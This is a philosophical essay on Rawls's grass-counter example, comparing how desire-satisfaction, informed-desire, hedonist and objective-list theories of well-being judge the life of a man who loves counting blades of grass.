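An objectivist can reply that the novelist longs to write because writing is worthwhile. The same reply is implausible for counting grass, which makes the example useful. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, distinguish subjectivism by the role it gives to "warrantless attitudes" in grounding well-being. Roughly, these are attitudes that nothing about their objects calls for. If the grass-counter's love of counting is warrantless and still makes counting good for him, subjectivism in this sense is true.

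Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) reserves "subjectivist" for theories on which a person gets to decide what makes his life go well. This makes most desire theories objectivist, because on them getting what he wants is good for him whether or not he agrees that it is. The only subjectivist theory left is one based on satisfaction with life as a whole. Suppose the grass-counter spends forty happy years on lawns, then at sixty-five judges that his life has gone badly. On an ordinary desire theory, he has still had a great deal of what is good for him. On the life-satisfaction theory, his own judgment determines how well his life has gone, so it looks worse. Rawls doesn't tell us what the man thinks of his life, so we can't use his case to decide between the two theories.

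### What he would want if he knew everything

The simplest desire theory holds that whatever a person actually wants is good for him. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink the liquid in a glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. The theory wrongly implies that drinking it would be good for him. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what a person would want if he had all the relevant information.

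Rawls's version of this view is Sidgwick's formula. As Heathwood points out, Sidgwick himself didn't accept the formula in the end. He settled on hedonism, and Rawls and others later took up the formula.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and sees which of his desires survive. A smoker might picture a diseased lung every time he reaches for a cigarette. Brandt didn't allow the therapist to praise, scold or use evaluative language, because he wanted only the facts to influence the person's desires.

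Railton asked a slightly different question. Imagine a version of the person who knows everything about himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. What would this better-informed self want the actual person to want? (Railton used the answer to define a person's good, but as Bruckner notes, he said in a footnote that this wasn't quite the same as the person's welfare. Later writers have mostly ignored the footnote.)

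There is a good reason to distinguish wanting from advising. Griffin, who called the grass-counter's aim crazy, observed that he might love caviar if he had the education to appreciate it. He doesn't, so giving him caviar now does him no favour. A theory that counts what the educated Griffin would want for himself wrongly implies that it does. An adviser who knew Griffin's actual tastes would recommend something else.

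If the grass-counter's informed self acts as his adviser, as Railton proposes, counting grass could be good for him even if full information would put his informed self off it. Suppose that full information would make him love number theory and find lawns very dull. His informed self would still have to advise the actual man, who enjoys nothing but counting and can't change. A sensible adviser would therefore tell him to count grass.

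### What would he find out?

To test the hope that full information would remove the man's desire to count grass, we can ask what he doesn't already know.

The grass-counter knows that his totals are useless and that nobody wants them. He also knows what mathematics is like, since he does it for a living. He can work out how many hours he will have spent on lawns by the time he dies, and the answer may well please him. He probably knows less about what it is like to love another person or to be moved by a string quartet. A vivid account of these might make him wish he were a different sort of man, but it would not have to make him want quartets as he now is, any more than a brilliant book about Bach would have to make a tone-deaf reader want to go to concerts.

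The only clear objection to his plan would be that counting grass isn't worth doing. But an informed-desire theorist can't tell him that without giving up the theory, as Heathwood warned, because the ideal self learns only *non-evaluative* facts. The definition of "fully informed" doesn't guarantee sensible tastes, but the phrase makes us think of a wise person, whom we expect to have them, so we can easily slip the judgment in anyway.

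Bruckner reaches a similar conclusion by asking where the desire came from. Philosophers who use such examples usually imagine a man who values something they think has no value, not one who has his facts wrong or reasons badly. Bruckner argues that because the man's desire didn't come from a lack of information, he would still have it if he were fully informed.

But information can remove a desire that ignorance never caused. Many people have stopped liking sausages after touring a factory, though they had no particular beliefs beforehand about how sausages are made. Bruckner describes someone who enjoys eating bulls' testicles only as long as he doesn't think about what they are. So the grass-counter might lose his desire to count grass after thinking hard about it. The safer conclusion is that information *need* not remove the desire. This is still a problem for an informed-desire theorist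 who wants to avoid Rawls's verdict, because the theorist has to rule out every possible grass-counter, including any whose desire would survive.

The sausage example also raises a doubt about what it would show if the desire did disappear. If I vividly imagined the inside of every stomach at a dinner party, I might stop wanting to go to dinner parties, but it wouldn't follow that they had never been good for me. Facts can change what people want, and only some of those changes look like improvements.

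### Trouble with the ideal self

Information may also not be what makes someone a good judge of his own life. Two papers from the 1990s, by David Sobel and Connie Rosati, persuaded many philosophers that full-information theories have deep problems, regardless of what they imply about the grass-counter.

Sobel argues that to compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and that for some pairs of lives no one person can do this. Part of what the grass-counter's life is like, for example, is that nothing else has ever given him any pleasure. An adviser who has also spent a lifetime in love with music cannot take up that point of view while remembering the music, and if he forgets the music, he can no longer compare the two lives. Rosati questions the adviser's authority. Someone who had lived through thousands of possible lives, and remembered them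 all, would have a very different personality from the man in the park, and she asks why the man should care what that person wants.

The adviser may also have bad motives. Heathwood imagines an adviser who despises his ignorant actual self and wishes him ill. A grass-counter's better-informed self could easily feel this way out of embarrassment. Requiring the adviser to want what is good for the man would fix this, but it would make the theory circular, because the adviser was supposed to explain what "good for the man" means. Shogenji makes the same complaint and concludes that an informed adviser is a useful guide only if we already have a theory of well-being for him to apply.

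On Shogenji's own theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions he is then aware of match the conditions he then values. This handles many cases of misinformation simply, without the imaginary self. If someone orders a dish he has never tried and hates it, he doesn't value the dish once he tastes it, so getting it does him no good.

Shogenji offers a way for a theory like this to criticise a person's values. As a first approximation, he counts a value as defective if pursuing it will predictably change what the person values and leave him dissatisfied. His example is a man who now finds becoming a musician and living in idle luxury equally attractive. If he chooses luxury, he will gradually get bored with it, run out of new indulgences he can afford and end up discontented. He would do better to acquire a musician's values, and we can tell him so without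 claiming that music is objectively better than luxury.

By this standard, counting grass would be a terrible choice for nearly everyone, because they would soon be bored. The grass-counter isn't bored, and if he is as keen on his ten-thousandth lawn as he was on his first, his love of counting isn't defective in Shogenji's sense. The theory seems to give the right result here, since it gives us good grounds for discouraging people who would find the work boring but none for discouraging him.

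Shogenji also refuses to treat intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence for or against a theory of well-being, partly because ideas of a good life vary so much between cultures. If he is right, it doesn't matter that most readers feel the grass-counter's life must be going badly. Few philosophers would go this far, and Rawls wouldn't, because his method of reflective equilibrium relies on considered judgments.

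### Counting every desire

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, observes that desire theorists usually respond to an awkward case by modifying the theory or by denying that the case is so awkward. The requirement of full information is one such modification. If it causes more problems than it solves, a desire theorist may prefer to go back to a theory based on what people actually want.

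To do that, he needs another answer to the man with the glass of petrol. Heathwood gives one, using the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Eating the pie would be bad for him on the whole, because it would make him ill and keep him from getting many other things he wants. But getting the pie can still be good in itself for him. If the world were going to end just after he finished it, he might as well eat it. So a desire theorist can explain why eating the pie would be a mistake without appealing to an ideal self.

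Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends a theory with no restrictions at all. It has three parts:

- Getting something one wants is always good in itself for the person who wants it, and failing to get it is always bad.
- How good or bad it is equals the strength of the desire.
- The value of a life, or of part of a life, is the sum of these amounts.

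We can apply this to an hour on the lawn and an hour of paid mathematics, using invented numbers. Suppose the grass-counter always wants to be counting grass, to have peace and quiet, and to be warm, each for its own sake. He also wants his fee, but only as a means, and most desire theorists leave such desires out. The lawn is chilly and his desk is next to a radiator.

| What he wants | Strength | Hour on the lawn | Hour at his desk |
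|---|---|---|---|
| To be counting grass | 9 | +9 | −9 |
| Peace and quiet | 3 | +3 | +3 |
| To be warm | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | | +10 | −4 |

In the week described earlier, he counted for 80 hours and did mathematics for 10. If meals, shopping and so on are the same either way, we can leave them out, and his well-being for the week is 80 × 10 − 10 × 4 = 760. With the full-time job, he counts for 50 hours and does mathematics for 40, so it is 50 × 10 − 40 × 4 = 340. Following his sister's advice cuts his weekly well-being by more than half. The calculation leaves out the beauty of number theory because he doesn't care about it.

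These sums depend on how things are, whether or not he feels or knows anything about them. Suppose he also wants his total to be accurate, and his clicker misses one press in a hundred. On Lukas's theory, his life goes slightly worse as a result, even if he never finds out. A hedonist would disagree, since the faulty clicker makes no difference to the man's pleasure. For Shogenji, an accurate total that doesn't exist can't add to the man's well-being, but an error he never notices doesn't subtract from it either. I suspect most people who cared about their totals would agree with Lukas and want a more accurate clicker.

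### One measly desire

Lukas is mainly concerned with desires that seem unrelated to the person's own life. He imagines wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, or wanting Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. On his theory, it would be good for him if these things were true. He accepts this, and tries to explain why it sounds absurd. A person has an enormous number of desires over a lifetime, most of them about his own body, work, family and friends. Among these, the wish about the atoms is "just one measly desire". We notice that it makes almost no difference to his well-being, and wrongly conclude that it makes none.

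This works well in the case of atoms. If someone has a million desires with an average strength of 5, a single desire with a strength of 1 makes up one five-millionth of the total. It would also work for an accountant who once, on a picnic, felt a mild urge to count the blades of grass around her blanket.

But Bruckner points out that it doesn't work when the odd desire organises a whole life, as it does in Rawls's example. In the invented week above, the desire to count grass contributes 80 × 9 − 10 × 9 = 630 of the 760 points, which is not negligible.

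Lukas also compares himself with the tennis player Roger Federer. Tennis matters far more to how Federer's life goes because Federer has far more desires about it. By the same reasoning, grass should matter to the grass-counter about as much as tennis matters to Federer. Critics will say that tennis takes skill and gives pleasure to millions. A subjectivist can accept this and say that it helps explain why so many people care about tennis. But these facts don't show that Federer would have gained nothing from tennis if nobody else had cared about it.

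Lukas also remarks, in discussing a man who has only two desires, that a theory may well give bizarre results in bizarre and improbable cases. The grass-counter is improbable, but a theory of what well-being *is* ought to hold for improbable people too, and Rawls used the example because he thought his definition held for them.

### Well off, but not admirable

Heathwood suggests that a desire can be open to moral or aesthetic criticism even when satisfying it does the person no harm. This might explain away our unease if the size of the desire can't. Counting grass is hardly immoral, but we can easily find it ugly or a waste of a rare talent. We might refuse to honor the grass-counter and still agree that he is enjoying himself very much.

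A critic can reply that this misdescribes how we feel. If an old friend gave up everything to count grass, we would mainly be worried about him, not disappointed by the lack of beauty in his life. That worry seems to be a judgment about his well-being, and it is the strongest reason to doubt Heathwood's diagnosis.

The desire theorist can fairly reply, though, that an old friend presumably used to like other things, such as his family, his garden and his friends. We worry because we expect him to miss them, or because we suspect that he is ill. Rawls's man has never liked anything else, so he has nothing to miss. When we imagine being him, we tend to assume he is bored because we would be. Careful readers disagree about whether any concern for his sake remains after we correct for this. Parfit, among others, thought that a good deal of it did.

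### Being drawn to it

Even a desire theorist who appeals to people's actual desires has to decide what counts as wanting something. Imagine a second man who counts the blades on every lawn he passes. He takes no pleasure in it and sees nothing appealing about it, but he can't walk on until he has finished. In one sense he wants to count, since he is disposed to do it. But it is hard to believe that each completed lawn makes his life better, apart from the relief of being able to leave.

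In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to go after something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only desires of the second kind bear on well-being. This excludes the desire of the man who can't walk on but keeps that of Rawls's grass-counter, who loves what he does.

Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, explains the attraction in terms of pleasure. On his account, a person's attitude makes something good for him exactly when he is disposed to take pleasure in it. Unlike hedonism, this view counts the thing itself as good for him, as well as the pleasure. Suppose a machine could give the grass-counter a perfect illusion of an endless lawn, with all the enjoyment of the real one. A hedonist would have to say that he loses nothing by plugging in, but Pallies can say that he loses the actual counting, which was one of the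 good things in his life.

Pallies also argues that approving of something isn't enough to make it good for you. He describes a woman, Eva, who walks to work through the park because her parents always told her it was better than walking through the city. She believes these walks are good for her, but she gets no pleasure of any kind from them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she slowly stopped believing this. The grass-counter could easily be in Eva's position with mathematics. He may sincerely believe that it is a noble subject and that doing it is good for him, but on Pallies's view, believing this wouldn't make it true.

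The philosopher Dale Dorsey holds nearly the opposite view. According to Kelley, Dorsey's theory makes a thing good for a person when he would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for him. A grass-counter who loved counting but was convinced, on reflection, that it did him no good would be right on this theory, whereas Pallies would tell him to trust his enjoyment.

Pallies mentions Rawls's example only to set it aside as a problem for subjectivists in general. He thinks they should not add a clause to their theories to exclude trivial pleasures. But his account covers only how attitudes make things good for people, and he leaves open whether knowledge and achievement might be good for them in some other way. So someone could agree with him that every hour on the lawn is good for the grass-counter and still think the man would be better off with a friend.

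## The view that it is good for him only if he can say what he sees in it

For Heathwood it is enough that counting genuinely attracts the grass-counter, and for Pallies it is enough that he is disposed to enjoy it. Bruckner also defends the grass-counter in a 2016 paper, but holds that getting what a person wants benefits them if and only if they could, if asked, describe it in a way that lets other people understand what they see in it. Bruckner takes the idea of such a description, a "desirability characterization", from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*.

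Nobody has to ask him for the explanation; he only has to be able to give it. A man who has never wondered why he wants a coat on a cold day could easily explain it, so the coat meets the condition. His listeners don't have to share his desire. Someone clumsy who hates mechanical problems can still see why another man would like to be a car mechanic. But the explanation has to make sense to outsiders. Bruckner imagines a cult member who wants to drink poison and can say only that his leader told him to. He fails the condition even if other members find that explanation perfectly clear.

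For Bruckner, devotion isn't enough either. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of caring, a person can care about something wholeheartedly just by never questioning it. Bruckner wants the grass-counter to be able to defend his counting to someone who doesn't already agree.

Passing the test shows only that getting what he wants does a person some good. A smoker who enjoys smoking passes, and Bruckner accepts that each cigarette does her some good, though smoking may be bad for her on the whole. So if the grass-counter passes, his hours on the lawn are worth something to him, but a life full of them may not be the best he could have. Rawls claimed more than this, since he was judging the man's whole plan.

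### The sunset and the lawn

Bruckner's main argument is an analogy. A woman wants to sit on her deck and watch the sunset. If we ask why, she might say that the colours are gorgeous, or that it's a pleasant way to end a hectic day, and nobody would doubt that watching it does her good. But suppose she says that she was brought up to watch the sunset and guesses it's a habit, and she can't think of anything about it that appeals to her. Bruckner concludes that watching it does her no good, just as always tying her left shoe first would do her no good.

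An ordinary desire can therefore fail the test. We seldom notice this with the desire to watch a sunset, because we like sunsets ourselves and can supply the explanation. We can't do that for counting grass, so the man has to tell us what he sees in it. Bruckner suggests that he might find counting soothing, like a walk on the beach. Or he might say that blades of grass look identical until you start counting them, and that he loves discovering how they differ. Bruckner argues that such answers are good enough for counting grass if they are good enough for watching sunsets.

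Some answers would fail. This is how Bruckner's test would apply to several that the grass-counter might give:

| His answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It relaxes me, like counting to ten with my eyes shut." | Passes | We can see how counting could relax someone |
| "No two blades are alike, and I love seeing that." | Passes | We can see the appeal of looking closely |
| "My father always did it." | Fails | This gives a cause of the desire and says nothing for counting |
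| "It's sexually gratifying." | Fails, unless he explains how | We understand the pleasure but not how grass provides it |
| "It prevents earthquakes." | Fails | It doesn't |
| "I just like it." | Fails | We still don't know what he likes about it |

The earthquake answer fails because Bruckner requires the description to be true. Otherwise a man could benefit from drinking powdered rhino horn simply because he believed it would cure his sexual problems.

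The last row needs more care, because "I like it" is sometimes a good answer. A heavy metal fan can say it without explaining further, since everyone knows that people get pleasure from music. Someone who wants a pin "for the pleasure of it" needs to say more, because we can't see what the pleasure would be. Bruckner treats counting grass like wanting the pin. In his view, a man who "just likes" counting grass or collecting goat hooves, and has no more to say about it, gets nothing good out of it.

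### What the critics leave out

Other philosophers have invented characters like the grass-counter to attack the desire theory. David Brink describes a person devoted to collecting lint, and Richard Kraut describes one who wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Both expect readers to see at once that these projects do nobody any good. Bruckner replies on the characters' behalf that a gigantic heap of lint might be delightful to look at, and that icicles make a lovely crash.

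Bruckner is more annoyed by how critics use Rawls's man. They cite his desire to count grass as an obvious example of one that doesn't matter to a person's good, without mentioning that Rawls thought the opposite. They also leave out the man's intelligence, his paid work and Rawls's remark that we would first look for some other explanation of his behaviour. Bruckner thinks these details make it hard to regard the man as alien, and he cites Sharon Street's demand that philosophers imagine such eccentrics fully before drawing conclusions from them.

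The complaint about borrowing is fair, but the missing details do little to make the counting intelligible. They show that the man is clever and can pay his rent, and neither fact explains what he likes about counting grass. If anything, he is harder to understand once we learn that he could be doing number theory.

For Rawls, counting is good for the man if a rational plan for him centres on it. Bruckner adds that the man must be able to say what he sees in it. Rawls didn't need to tell us whether he could, because his own view doesn't require it. We know that the man enjoys counting, but not whether he would talk happily about the differences between blades or just shrug and go back to work. On Bruckner's view, whether counting is good for him depends on which he would do.

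### People who can't explain what they want

A hungry baby can't describe the appeal of milk, but milk is obviously good for her. Bruckner replies that his account covers only normal adults. He argues that what is good for something depends on what kind of thing it is, and adults can reflect on their desires and give reasons for them. He admits that he has no theory of well-being for infants, dogs or dolphins.

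He makes the same exception for an adult who can never explain any of her desires. But the exception doesn't cover someone who can explain most of her desires but can't explain a particular one. Bruckner describes a woman who wants to walk on the beach and can't say why. If she finds walking in parks and woods relaxing, we can ask whether walking on the beach relaxes her too, and a yes is enough. If she can neither agree nor disagree with anything we suggest, Bruckner concludes that walking on the beach isn't good for her.

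This has an implausible consequence. The grass-counter solves difficult problems for paying clients, so he can presumably explain himself well enough in general. If he still can't say what he sees in counting grass, he fails the test. But if a stroke then left him unable to explain anything, the test would no longer apply to him, and counting grass could be good for him after all.

### Does he need a sympathetic audience?

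People understand one another partly because they value similar things. If the grass-counter has to make sense to his listeners, what is good for him might seem to depend on who is listening. Bruckner considers a present-day American who wants to marry his boyfriend and has to explain this to twelfth-century Muslims. They might be unable to see how the marriage could be good, but surely that doesn't affect how good it would be for him.

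Bruckner answers that we can understand a desire without sharing the values behind it. He uses Anscombe's example of a trapped Nazi, about to die, who sets up a mortar to kill some nearby Jews because he thinks that is how a Nazi should spend his last hour. We are appalled, but we know what he sees in it. By the same reasoning, the twelfth-century listeners could understand the marriage. Bruckner admits that people need a good deal in common even to hold a conversation, and he doesn't expect anyone to explain himself to a wholly alien form of life.

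He also points out that "comprehensible" doesn't mean "comprehended", just as a paper can be publishable before anyone has published it. So the grass-counter can pass even if everyone in the park finds him baffling. This deals with the worry about audiences, but it makes the test harder to use. If half the park sees the appeal of counting grass and the other half doesn't, we need a way to tell which half is right. Bruckner says he doesn't need to explain who will understand what, any more than an objectivist needs to explain who will want the things worth wanting.

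### Counting for the sake of calm

If the grass-counter says that he counts because it soothes him, he may seem to want calm and to count only as a means to it. Giving a reason for a final end would then seem to show that it wasn't one, and most desire theorists hold that only the satisfaction of final ends makes a life go better in itself.

Bruckner replies that there are two ways of wanting one thing for the sake of another. Someone may want a hammer purely as a means, to drive in a nail so that he can build a house and keep warm in winter. But when someone walks in the park for pleasure, the pleasure is part of the walk, and he can want the walk for its own sake because it is pleasant. The grass-counter could want to count for its own sake in the same way.

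We could find out which by offering the grass-counter a pill that would make him as calm as counting does. If he takes it and stops counting, he only wanted to be calm. If he turns it down because he wants to be *counting* calmly, counting is a final end for him and the calm is part of what he likes about it.

The questions do stop somewhere. If he says that counting is pleasant, and we can see how, it would be silly to ask what he sees in pleasure. Bruckner treats pleasure, health and beauty as things whose appeal needs no further explanation.

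### Understandable and still a waste of time

One of the journal's referees told Bruckner that he had missed the point. The referee said that critics can understand why a man might count grass, but they object that the activity is worthless, and that getting something worthless isn't good in itself for anyone, even if it brings pleasure.

Bruckner answers that these are the same charge. If counting gives the man an experience of beauty, it has a point, so it isn't a waste of time. He adds that a critic who starts from the premise that counting is worthless leaves a desire theorist no way to reply. A hedonist could dismiss virtue just as quickly by assuming that nothing unpleasant can be good for anyone.

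The second part of the answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but the first part isn't convincing. Most people can explain why they spent an evening scrolling through videos of strangers' kitchens, and many still think they wasted it. A critic can understand everything the grass-counter says about the variety of grass and still conclude that it doesn't amount to much. The critic bases that judgment on the grass-counter's answer and doesn't have to assume it beforehand.

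Bruckner also has to explain why it should matter to the man's well-being that other people can understand him. His first reply is that the condition brings theory and intuition closer together, because it excludes desires that nobody can explain, and we can learn to accept the odd ones that people can explain. His second is that a successful description *justifies* a desire. If a woman says she wants something because a drug always gives her that desire, we know why she wants it, but she hasn't given us any reason to think getting it would be good for her.

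This second reply is in tension with what Bruckner says about objectivism. Critics may suspect that words like "beautiful" and "challenging" pass his test because beauty and challenge are worth having whether or not anyone wants them. His view would then be a hybrid theory, like the one William Lauinger develops in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*. Bruckner denies this, because vile desires can pass his test too. A man might want to microwave cats and explain that he despises them. No objectivist would say that his hatred makes this worth doing, but Bruckner accepts that it would be good for the man, though morally terrible.

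But "I despise cats" justifies the desire only in the very thin sense that it lets us see the appeal. If that is all Bruckner means by justification, he still hasn't explained why the man should be better off because other people can see the appeal. If he means that the man has good reason to want what he wants, he needs to say where the reason comes from, and it is hard to do this without bringing back the idea that some things are worth wanting. His best option may be to say that adults are creatures who answer for their desires, and that doing so is part of living well for them. But that sounds more like perfectionism than a desire theory.

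### Is pleasure doing the work?

Most of the answers Bruckner suggests mention pleasure or something that usually causes it, so a hedonist may think his view is just hedonism. He replies that he and his wife were delighted when they bought a dishwasher, but the delight wore off. They still want not to wash dishes by hand, and he thinks they are still better off, although the dishwasher no longer gives them any pleasure. This isn't a very strong counterexample, because a hedonist could say that they are better off because they escape a chore they dislike. Bruckner also thinks that becoming famous can be good for someone who wanted fame yesterday and doesn't care about it today. That case does separate his view from hedonism, but many desire theorists would disagree with him about it.

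The grass-counter enjoys what he wants to do, so a hedonist and Bruckner will both agree that counting grass is good for him if he can explain what he likes about it. They disagree if he is just as happy but can't explain it, and there the hedonist seems to have the better answer.

Lin (2016), in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, makes a similar objection from within the desire theory. Lin finds Bruckner's verdicts plausible but calls his explanation of them "unmotivated and implausible". Lin argues that if something about counting attracts the man, that is enough to make counting good for him, and being able to describe the attraction adds nothing.

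Lin's proposal explains the sunset case at least as well as Bruckner's does. The woman who watches out of habit has nothing to say because nothing about the sunset appeals to her. If she watched it every evening with tears in her eyes and still couldn't say why, few people would think it did nothing for her. Lack of attraction also explains why counting does nothing for the man who can't walk past a lawn until he has finished counting it, whether or not he can say anything about it.

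Bruckner and Michael Wolf replied to Lin in *Belief, Desire, and Giving and Asking for Reasons* (2018). They argue that the two accounts cover the same cases because of what it is to have a desire. They rely on conceptual role semantics, roughly the view that a concept gets its meaning from its role in our thinking and reasoning. They conclude that Lin has helpfully restated Bruckner's account but has not replaced it.

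But two things can always go together even though only one of them explains the benefit. A patient's temperature and the reading on a good thermometer rise and fall together, but only the temperature makes him feel ill. Similarly, a man's ability to say what he loves about counting is excellent evidence that it does him good, but it is much less plausible that he benefits *because* he can say it.

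### Doing without the condition

Some desire theorists think the grass-counter's desire doesn't have to pass any test to count. Mariqueo-Russell (2019), in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires*, collects several arguments that pointless desires count as much as others of the same strength. Joseph Mendola thinks that counting grass is no worse for a person than some revered religious practices. Simon Keller argues that if someone is going to pursue a crazy goal, it is surely better for him to achieve it than to fail, so a grass-counter who keeps an accurate tally is doing better than one who keeps losing his place.

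Keller's argument applies just as well to a man who can't explain himself. If he is three weeks into a lawn and loses count, it is natural to feel sorry for him without first hearing what he sees in grass. But this compares succeeding with failing at something he already wants. A critic can agree that failing would be bad for him and deny that succeeding adds anything good to his life, much as Griffin did.

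## The view that a worthless end cannot make a life go well

The best-known case against Rawls's verdict is a single paragraph in Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. In Parfit's version, the grass-counter knows that he could make great progress in some especially useful part of applied mathematics, but he would still rather count grass. If what is best for a person is whatever he would prefer once he knew the facts, then counting could be better for him than "achieving great and useful mathematical results". Parfit suggests that we may be unable to accept this.

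Parfit attacked a version of the desire theory that he had already restricted in two ways. He limited it to desires about a person's own life, because it seems absurd that you benefit when a sick stranger you once met recovers without your knowing. He also argued that it should count what people want for their lives as a whole. Otherwise someone could benefit you by addicting you to a drug that gives no pleasure, as long as you woke up every morning with a strong desire for it and a full supply. The grass-counter's desire meets both restrictions, since it is about his own life and a life of counting is what he wants on the whole. As Barrett points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (2025), a desire can seem worthless even when it plainly concerns the person who has it, like the desire to have exactly 92 friends.

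### What Parfit changed

Parfit doesn't mention two of Rawls's stipulations, that counting is the man's only pleasure and that nobody can change him. He also makes the mathematics useful to other people, which complicates the test a little. If the man's work would improve flood warnings, we might resent his choice on behalf of people who live near rivers, and mistake our resentment for a judgment about how well his own life is going. We can correct for this by imagining that he could prove deep theorems with no practical use. It still seems a pity that he counts grass instead, though perhaps less of one.

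Denying that counting is *better* for him than great mathematics is also easier than denying that it does him any good. Someone can think that discovering a vaccine would be better for a person than doing crosswords and still think the crosswords do her some good. So Parfit's case might show that the desire theory implies the wrong ranking of the man's options, but an objectivist needs a further argument to show that counting adds nothing to his life.

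Parfit thinks his objection may have less force against Preference-Hedonism, the view that only experiences matter and that an experience is good for someone if he wants it while he is having it. He notes that people who take certain painkillers report that the sensation is unchanged but that they no longer dislike it. This suggests to him that a pain is bad because the person dislikes it, not the other way round. If so, it is plausible that any experience a person wants is truly pleasant and good for him, however bizarre we find his tastes. Parfit makes a possible exception for sadistic pleasures, but this would not cover counting grass. The objection is therefore weaker in the case of Rawls's man, who enjoys counting grass, than in the case of Parfit's, who may only prefer to do it.

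### Why an imaginary man matters

Parfit doesn't think it is an adequate defence for a desire theorist to reply that nobody is like this, and that well-informed people actually want only things we can accept as good for them. Anyone who agrees that the imaginary man's preference might be bad for him has already given up the theory in that case, even if it works for everybody else.

Parfit says little more about this, but the reason is probably that the desire theory is meant to explain what is good for people. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks coins are worth money because they are round. Every coin in his till is round, so he never makes a mistake at work. But a worthless round button would show he is wrong about why coins are worth money, even if nobody ever brings one into the shop. Similarly, if wanting something isn't enough to make it good for the grass-counter, it is doubtful that friendship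 is good for the rest of us simply because we want it.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (2020), gives a more practical reason to consider odd cases: we need them to tell the rival theories apart, since those theories mostly agree about ordinary lives. This is fair-minded of him, because he is a desire theorist and such cases are usually used against desire theories. He adds that Parfit never quite says whether he rejects the verdict on the grass-counter.

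### Lint and icicles

Kraut's icicle-smasher and Brink's lint collector raise the same problem for the desire theory. Kraut says we fail to see why knocking down icicles is worth the man's while. Bruckner's suggestion that a heap of lint might be delightful to look at makes the collector easier to understand, but it doesn't fully answer Brink, who is objecting to the form of the theory. Brink complains that desire theorists attach importance to satisfying desires "without in any way constraining the content of desire". The theory gives the same explanation of why a friendship or a bag of lint is good for someone, which is that he wants it.

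Kraut argues in *Desire and the Human Good* that such theories are too accepting of the desires we happen to have, because they don't give us enough ways to evaluate what we want. He thinks ancient and medieval theories of the good do better here, although they seem too narrow.

Kraut's complaint is easiest to appreciate when someone has to choose which desires to have. Heathwood describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. You would then get far more of what you want than you will in your present life. Heathwood suspects that very few people with a reasonably decent life would consider the offer. But a desire theorist might explain their reluctance by their attachment to the friends and projects they already have.

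Suppose the parents of a newborn baby, who has no projects yet, can give her one of two harmless pills. One will make her love playing music all her life, and the other will make her love counting grass just as much. Musicians need instruments, teachers and luck, and many never play as well as they want to. Grass is free, and there is always more of it. If all that matters is how fully she gets what she wants, the grass pill looks like the better choice, but I doubt that many parents would give it to her. That may be partly because they would like to hear her play, and because music would probably bring her friends. Even allowing for that, most of us would probably think that she had missed out with the grass pill.

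This is a serious problem for the desire theory, though it doesn't settle what is good for the grass-counter. Being unlucky in one's desires is different from gaining nothing when they are satisfied. Someone with a rare allergy may be able to eat only turnips, and we can think this a great misfortune without denying that turnips are good for him. Rawls accepted that the grass-counter may be unlucky to have the nature he has. The desire theorist must explain *why* he is unlucky if he will get nearly everything he wants.

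### What the list finds missing

Parfit calls objectivist accounts of well-being objective list theories. He suggests the list might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Guy Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposes a list of six goods, which can be used to assess the life of Rawls's grass-counter.

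| Good | Does the grass-counter have it? |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Only if finishing a lawn counts |
| Friendship | No, since he doesn't enjoy company |
| Happiness | Probably |
| Pleasure | Yes, for 80 hours a week |
| Self-respect | Perhaps, if he can do without admirers |
| Virtue | Possibly, since he pays his way and harms nobody |

The grass-counter does better on Fletcher's list than one might expect, but Fletcher doesn't say how much each good counts, or whether a life can be good without all six. An objectivist who gives pleasure a lot of weight could conclude that the man's life is going fairly well, while one who thinks nobody can live well without friends will think it is going badly. Either way, the lack of friends may matter more than the grass. A man who counted grass all day and went home to a family he loved would have a much stronger claim to be living well.

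Achievement is harder to judge. Fletcher notes that achieving something involves succeeding in an aim, and the grass-counter succeeds in his whenever he finishes a lawn. If success is enough, his life is full of achievements. If only worthwhile aims count, the objectivist needs a standard of worth beyond success itself.

Critics often complain that such lists are arbitrary. Fletcher replies that explanation has to stop somewhere in every theory. A hedonist can't easily say why pleasure is good for people, and a desire theorist can't easily say why satisfying people's desires is good for them. He also suggests testing a list by imagining two people whose lives contain the same goods, giving one of them something extra, and asking whether she is now better off.

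An extra friend passes this test easily. If the extra thing is an accurate count of the blades of grass in a lawn, and neither person cares about grass, almost everyone, including subjectivists, will say that it makes no difference. To test subjectivism, we have to give the count to someone who longs for it, and whether that makes the person's life better is the original disagreement. The test may help objectivists improve their lists, but it is unlikely to persuade anybody who sides with Rawls.

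Fletcher has a good answer to the worry that a list of goods might include things a person doesn't care about. All six of his goods partly consist of positive attitudes. Nobody can benefit from friends he feels nothing for, because they aren't his friends. So Fletcher's view doesn't imply that the grass-counter would be better off going to dinner parties he hates. The drawback is that the grass-counter could then have very little of what is on the list.

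### Why does counting score so low?

Perfectionists try to explain why certain things belong on the list. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Michael Prinzing argues that they are good for us because they fulfil our nature. We are organisms, so health is good for us. We are also emotional, rational and social beings, so it is good for us to be happy, to succeed in our goals and to have close relationships. The grass-counter lacks close relationships, but he may well be healthy, happy and successful in his goals.

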